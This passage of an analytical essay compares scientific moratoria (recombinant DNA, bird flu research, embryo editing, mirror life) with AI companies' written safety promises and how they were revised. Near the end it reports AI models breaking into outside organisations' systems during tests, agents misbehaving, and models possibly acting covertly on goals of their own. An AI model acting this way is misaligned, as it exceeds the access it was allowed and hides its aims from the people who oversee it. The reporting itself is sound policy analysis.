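Many scientists protested, but they complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Grace (2015) came to the same conclusion in her case study *The Asilomar Conference* and noted that nobody enforced the halt. A secret breach might have left no trace, but a scientist who broke the halt could hardly have published the result,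 so there was presumably little credit to gain.

Other features of the request made it easy to accept. Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short, partly so colleagues would agree to it. Anyone could tell whether an experiment was on the list, and the meeting gave people a date to wait for. The eleven signers included Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Unlike most signers of the 2023 AI pause letter, they were asking others to give up work they could have done themselves.

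Preparations to make money from the research went ahead during the halt. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter. Niels Reimers, a Stanford licensing manager, noted that it was awkward to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said that he would not profit personally. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most scientists in the field did not learn of the application until after the meeting. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

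### What Asilomar decided

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. Lawyers, officials and journalists also attended. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if recombinant DNA hurt somebody. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one. Nearly everyone voted for the recommendations, except Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, who voted against them.

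In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. This bound almost all academic researchers, because the NIH paid for most of their work. Companies were not bound, but Grace found that they followed the guidelines anyway, and more strictly than most universities did. They had good reason to, and more money to spend on safety. Academics complied less fully than they had during the halt. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

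The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978 as evidence of safety built up, and by 2015 they placed few limits on recombinant DNA research. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

Hardly any of the dangers people feared in 1974 came about. Watson turned against the moratorium he had signed and called it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. But a small chance of a terrible accident can justify a seven-month delay even if the accident never happens, and nobody at the time had the evidence to rule one out.

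It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria that biologists developed as a precaution were supposed to die outside a laboratory, but they turned out to be hardier than people thought. Grace adds that the value of such precautions depends on the type of disaster. If organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate, the procedures prevent half the harm from a mild stomach bug. If a single escape would wreck civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. She doubts that the scientists would have stopped the whole field if it had looked dangerous but nobody could prove it, since many wanted to continue and some believed on principle that nobody should ever constrain science.

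### Weapons, ethics and who decides

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military use of the new methods. Yi recounts that the organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not invite him. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent.

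The organisers said they left weapons off the agenda at Asilomar because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this a pretence and says the organisers feared an alarmist reaction. The Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to Asilomar, had signed the convention but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. Discussing weapons there would probably not have changed Soviet plans, though it might have made other countries more suspicious of them.

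The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, makes the broader criticism that the meeting served to support a decision already taken to have the NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to leave out the most fundamental questions. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly sees Asilomar's legacy more as self-government by scientists than as any particular set of rules.

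Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They thought a similar meeting could not settle a dispute like the one over stem cells, where people disagree about ethics rather than what the experiments will do. One of the working groups at Asilomar did warn about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

Their reply is a good defence of the agenda, since molecular biologists had no special authority on eugenics or arms control and might have argued about both for days. But it doesn't explain why the people who wanted to do the experiments should also have decided how safe they had to be. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, all noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the discussion, said he would probably have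 explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

The organisers also wanted to keep lawmakers out. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". In that respect Asilomar resembles the voluntary measures that companies take to prevent a law, and it worked, since Congress considered controls but never passed any. Unlike the promises made under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, the scientists' promises became rules that somebody else could enforce, at least on scientists who wanted grants.

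### The bird flu pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier called his version probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Both teams wanted to publish, because knowing which genetic changes let the virus spread might help others recognise a threatening strain in the wild.

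The US government's biosecurity advisers first recommended that the journals leave out some details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that this compromise proved unworkable, so the advisers had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 they backed publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it had ended in February 2013, the same week the US government published new rules for studying dangerous pathogens.

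This was a real delay, but it only partly meets the definition of restraint. Berg's committee stopped because its members were unsure whether the experiments were safe. The flu researchers thought their experiments were important and safe enough, but stopped because other people were frightened. They wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments review the rules, and they resumed work once they thought both had happened.

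The government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and set up a panel to review such experiments before the government funded them. By early 2019 the panel had cleared further H5N1 work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams.

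The COVID-19 pandemic renewed the dispute, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more experiments, but it did not go as far as an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A year later President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a stricter policy.

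The U.S. Government released that policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review projects that come close to meeting this definition. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, called it the first explicit prohibition on such research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

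The ban has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded research, which a working group is to consider separately, and the government concedes that stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. It also does not cover work done only on computers, including the design of new organisms, unless that work involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns.

The list of banned results is also much vaguer than the one in the Berg letter. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain suspended for now. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads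 slowly and can be treated. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and said the government should pay for safer laboratories instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Detailed guidance was due from mid-November 2026.

Funders can evidently stop publicly funded work very quickly. But the flu researchers never accepted that they should give up their research, and they resumed it each time the government let them.

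### Heritable gene editing

Edits to a sick adult's genes end with that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. CRISPR, a method that came into use around 2012, made both kinds of editing much easier. In 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, joined Berg, Baltimore and others in asking scientists not to make babies from edited embryos while society discussed the risks. They did not ask anyone to stop editing embryos in the laboratory. *Trust in Science* points out that they presented their appeal as a continuation of Asilomar.

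In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few American scientists had known about his plans, but none had raised the alarm in public, so nobody enforced the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos until after the girls were born. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

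In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and CRISPR co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed that countries forbid it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Governments did not adopt the plan, although dozens of countries already ban the practice. The United States does so indirectly. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

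Scientists are still asking for a halt. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, and they repeated the call in November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Their members mostly treat existing patients, so they would lose little from a ban on editing embryos but could lose a lot if a badly edited baby turned the public against gene therapy. In June 2026, after a team at Columbia University reported more precise editing of human embryos, Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued for waiting at least ten more years, partly because few patients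 need embryo editing.

Some investors disagree. Undark (2026) describes an "accelerating commercial push" by three American start-ups: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the companies blamed a shortage of money and internal conflict, so neither closure was an act of restraint.

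Lucas Harrington, a former student of Doudna's, founded Preventive, and its investors include Sam Altman. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company is considering working abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, because of the restrictions on the FDA. Harrington says the company is still doing preclinical research and wants to develop the technology responsibly. Careful AI companies describe themselves similarly, but Preventive would be entering a field that most of its leading scientists have asked people to stay out of.

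### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but biologists are working towards artificial cells and have already made some mirror-image proteins.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that attack bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and few natural enemies could limit its spread. On 12 December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned about this in the journal Science and published a 299-page technical report. They said nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.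 They also asked other scientists to stop work towards mirror bacteria and funders not to support it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

One of the 38 was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been trying to make a mirror cell. She changed direction in 2023, a year before the public warning, after studying the risks in detail. This is the clearest example of a builder giving up a goal because of her own fears. She had no rival close to the goal and no product or customers to lose, and she could keep working on ordinary artificial cells.

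The request does not cover research on mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A United Nations University brief quotes the UN's scientific advisers as calling the risks of these molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". Chemists therefore have an obvious place to stop, before self-replicating life, though some techniques for making large mirror molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer.

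Many organisations have since supported the scientists' position. Participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement in 2025 that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created", according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). Neither organisation speaks for its government.

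Funders have moved more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that major funders had not imposed a moratorium at once. The United States went further when its July 2026 policy ruled out funding the creation of mirror organisms. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu, and some scientists thought a ban was premature.

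### Why some halts held

The cases differ in ways that should affect how hard it was to stop.

| Case | What builders gave up | Groups able to do it | Who paid | Clarity of the forbidden act | Length of the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some valuable experiments, while most of the field continued | Few, but rising fast | Mostly the NIH | High: two described types | Seven months, then graded rules |
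| Bird flu, voluntary pause | Experiments central to the laboratories involved | A handful | Public funders | Fairly high | About a year |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Public money for certain flu, SARS and MERS work | A few dozen at most | US government | Disputed, with exemptions | Just over three years |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | Public money for work on many pathogens | Many | US government | Low | 19 months so far |
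| Heritable editing | A possible fertility business | Many | Private investors could | High: no pregnancy from an edited embryo | No agreed halt, and one known breach |
| Mirror life | A distant scientific goal | None yet | Mostly public funders | High: no self-replicating mirror organism | Two years so far, with no end date |

A simple explanation would be that builders stop when they lose little by stopping and when their funders can force them to. Mirror life fits this explanation well but is a weak test of it, because the scientists who gave the warning thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and nobody has yet had to decide against making one that they knew how to make.

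The recombinant DNA case fits less well. Scientists gave up valuable experiments that they could have done that week, and no funder forced them to. The NIH guidelines came more than a year after the halt ended. Researchers may have guessed that the NIH would punish anyone who ignored Berg, but Grace mostly credits social pressure. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such an agreement was possible because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today.

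Bird flu research is an exception because the researchers resumed it after their own pause and again after the government's. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, governments paid for them, and there was no product to sell. If a small sacrifice and dependence on funders were enough to make researchers stop, this should have been one of the easiest lines of research to give up. The researchers believed that the work could help prevent a pandemic and that they could do it safely. Society might have lost little if the work had stopped, but these laboratories would have lost a central part of their research.

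So it matters what work a builder has left after stopping. Berg dropped one experiment and won a Nobel Prize partly for a related one, and Adamala could still work on ordinary artificial cells. The flu laboratories had less other work to turn to. Even at Asilomar, as Yi reports, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained that virologists had shaped the discussion and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria. An AI company that stopped making more capable models would be in a worse position than any of them, because those models are its main business and it has no public funder that could make its rivals stop too.

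The only edited babies known to the public are the three from He's project. This is surprising, because many laboratories and clinics could attempt heritable editing, private investors are willing to pay for it, and research funders have little power to prevent it. National laws and He's prison sentence have probably deterred some people. Demand is also weak, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If Preventive finds a country that will let it proceed, the outcome will help show how much of the restraint came from the law and how much from a lack of customers.

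## AI companies' written safety promises and what became of them

The biologists who signed the Berg letter specified two types of experiment to halt, so anyone could tell whether a colleague had broken the halt. AI companies began writing down safety promises in 2023, but breaches of most of these promises are much harder to detect. A promise that binds a company should stay specific through revisions, and outsiders should be able to check it. The company should also keep the promise when doing so becomes expensive, and support a law that requires the same thing.

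### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They also promised to invite outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

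None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model, whatever the tests found. They belong at step 3 (procedures) of the six-step scale.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, grades all 16 companies against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, giving points only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its files and had good reasons not to describe its security, but the public had no way of knowing whether it had kept its word.

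At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in them which levels of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The 16 included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR's comparison of published policies covers only 12.

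Nobody could enforce the Seoul promises, but some people tried to shame Google into keeping them. Google gave the public access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its word, and Google replied that it had honoured its commitments. The letter was a sign that a safety norm was forming, though it was the only punishment Google faced.

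### How a threshold triggers a safeguard or a halt

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. All three companies identified abilities that would make a model dangerous and promised to test new models for them. If a model had such an ability, the company would put specific safeguards in place before going further.

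One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had to add *classifiers* to such a model, which are smaller AI programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. It also had to protect the model's weights better against theft. It could not release the model until these safeguards were ready, and it had to pause training if its safeguards in general were not keeping up.

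OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. A model with *High* capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could open up new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the *critical capability level*. The company wrote in 2024 that it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model came close to one of these levels before the safeguards were ready.

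| Company, mid-2025 | What counted as dangerous | What the company undertook to do | What it allowed itself if rivals were careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Helping amateurs make weapons, or greatly speeding up AI research | Add safeguards before release, and pause training if they lagged behind | Lower its requirements, after admitting the overall risk |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Add safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Lower its requirements, on four conditions |
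| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level, for instance in hacking or biology | Protect the weights and add safeguards before release | Not adopt some of the safeguards |

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its newest models needed the stricter safeguards against weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this was hard to judge because the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

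Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards even though it wasn't sure that the threshold applied, so the written policy did change what the company did. Anthropic described the costs as reasonable, which made this a fairly easy test of the policy. The uncertainty also weakened another purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it clear evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that "we can't rule it out" persuaded few people.

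### Anthropic's promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from Anthropic's original policy saying the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

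Anthropic revised the details of its safety policy several times. In October 2024 it admitted to a few small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic had also planned to tighten its safeguards automatically once a model could survive and copy itself without help, but it now treated that ability only as a reason to test further. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its stricter security standard, which it first had to meet that month, need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

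Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and few employees can steal a model. It also added thresholds, including one for models that could help a state's weapons programme. But it twice loosened a requirement at about the time the requirement became hard to meet, as one would expect if Anthropic were changing the policy to fit its circumstances rather than following it.

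On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and removed the promise to pause even if others did not. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic put the strongest safeguards among its recommendations for the industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

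Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was the race argument. It wrote that a careful developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's announcement gave three more reasons: the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, the American government had turned towards growth and competition, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

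The last reason is the most convincing, because a company can't be expected to do what nobody knows how to do. But Anthropic also wrote that it had recognised this problem when it made the promise in 2023. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models became that dangerous. A promise to stop at that point would have put some pressure on governments, because they would have found it hard to ignore a leading company that shut down its training for lack of their help. Anthropic withdrew the promise early, and so gave up this pressure before finding out whether it worked.

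Anthropic also never had to keep the promise when doing so would have hurt the company. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while reckless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", and said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels of danger. In its defence, Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always have met them, but chose not to. Keeping the promise in name only would have been worse than openly dropping it.

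Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the change closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anybody else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. This loss of trust is probably the greatest harm to the norm, because a company's promise to stop is useful to its rivals only if they believe it. Anthropic, the company best known for making such a promise, did not break its own rules, since the policy had always allowed for changes. But it showed anyone relying on the promise that a new document could remove it.

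Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In the July version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This commits it to nothing, because nobody could show that a company had failed to consider something. Yet Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks in November. Apparently no clause obliged it to. Anthropic still seems willing to delay models now that the promise is gone, but that willingness depends on what its leaders think at the time.

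### "We will if others do"

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI made its own requirements depend on rivals. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether its models could spread disinformation.

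Two other companies had made similar exceptions before OpenAI did so. Anthropic put one in a footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic's old promise was therefore less absolute than it sounded, and by the spring of 2025 all three leading companies had given themselves a way out of their commitments if a rival was careless.

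Such clauses can gradually weaken a norm. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 30. Each of the four has promised only to remain more protective than the newcomer, so each can drop to 35 without breaking its promise. If the newcomer later drops to 20, they can all drop to 25. The least careful company able to build the technology then sets the standard for everyone, while the other four can still truthfully say that they are more careful than a competitor.

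OpenAI's condition about the overall risk of severe harm should prevent this, but it may not. Suppose the newcomer's model raises the yearly chance of a terrible attack by 4 percentage points. A second unprotected model adds only 1 point, since criminals can already use the first, and the next two add half a point each. Each of the three later companies can argue that its own contribution is small, but together they add 2 points, half as much as the newcomer. Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every bowl, could reason in a similar way.

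Clauses like these can also make a norm possible. In another invented case, adopting a safeguard costs a company 10 if it acts alone, because customers leave for its rivals, and 2 if every company adopts it. The lower risk is worth 1 to the company if it acts alone and 6 if they all act. A company acting alone therefore has a net loss of 9, so it will probably abandon any unconditional promise or never make one. But it risks nothing by promising to adopt the safeguard if all the others do, and if every company signs that promise, each has a net gain of 4.

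Conditional promises last only if companies can see what the others are doing. Suppose a company gets 4 if it keeps the safeguard along with the others. If it secretly drops the safeguard while the others keep theirs, it still gets most of the benefit, worth 5, and takes customers worth another 3, for a total of 8. If the others notice and drop their safeguards too, it gets nothing. Conditional promises therefore need outside checks even more than unconditional ones do, because each company's conduct depends on what it believes about the others.

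Anthropic's present policy contains promises of this more useful kind for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

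OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, whereas under these promises Anthropic would strengthen its own if rivals are careful. But neither promise to delay covers the case that worries people most, a close race in which one competitor is reckless. Anthropic could then carry on without breaking either promise, because it would not have a significant lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. If every company adopted the same wording, the industry could be stable with everyone careful or with nobody careful. For a careless industry to become careful, some companies would have to be careful before the others were.

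Anthropic has restricted its own use of the argument that rivals are already creating the risk. If its case for proceeding relies heavily on that argument, the chief executive can't approve it alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors, must also agree, and Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors. OpenAI promises to admit publicly that it is making an adjustment, so if either company uses the argument, outsiders should at least find out.

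### Who checks the promises

Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The company acknowledges as a limitation that the models might be better at covert action than it believes. Readers can examine and dispute this argument, which was much harder to do when companies published only test scores.

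Anthropic must have an outsider review a risk report only if the report covers models that could automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In February Anthropic said none of its models required such a review yet, though it was running trials. It wants reviewers who know the subject, have no financial interest in the company and don't depend on such work for their whole income. Reviewers may publish their criticisms. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for a review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. These rules are better than those for the factory auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, but Anthropic still proposes its own reviewers.

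Anthropic will also commission a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like the certification of chemical companies under Responsible Care, which had no discernible effect on pollution. Anthropic grades its own progress on a further set of goals, which it does not treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. A company may therefore meet a non-binding goal promptly, at least when the goal is a research problem it wanted to solve anyway.

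The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index pays more attention to substance. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against building superintelligence, and a grade that averages 35 indicators can hide a lot. Still, the index and the study by Wang and colleagues both found that companies differ widely, and each found them weakest on something that would be expensive to fix.

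Transparency laws in California and New York, and similar rules in the European Union, have made part of this voluntary practice compulsory, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these laws. The norm has grown stronger in this respect, because large companies must now have a framework.

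Under California's SB 53, the state can also fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Companies may keep separate documents simply because the laws use different definitions, but doing so also lets them put their more ambitious promises where a regulator is less likely to enforce them.

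### Incident reports and a restricted release

The companies' conduct in 2026 was more encouraging than their written promises, because they described their own accidents in a detail that few companies in any industry provide. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

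Some of this disclosure was unavoidable, because the owners of the affected systems knew or would have found out. Large developers must also report serious incidents to California. But companies also published cases that did little damage and that outsiders might never have noticed, and once one company did so, others followed. People outside the industry have also begun to complain about late reports. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about a June incident until September, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In October, Philadelphia police objected to a two-month delay by Anthropic. Incident disclosure is becoming a safety norm when outsiders expect a report within days and protest if it takes months.

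On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its models taking unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes some tests less realistic and others impossible, so Anthropic gave up something it wanted because of the danger, though only in testing.

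Anthropic gave up more in April, when it kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because of the model's skill at hacking. It let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, later found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay at step 4 was about two months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company also lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

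Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after it removed the promise to pause. The thresholds in its policy at the time covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking by users. So no written threshold required the company's clearest act of restraint that year. Rivals can't plan around a company being more careful than it has promised to be.

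Reporting an accident afterwards also demands much less of a company than heeding a warning beforehand. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, the people OpenAI employed to notice the danger did notice it, but their work did not influence the decisions that mattered.

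### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

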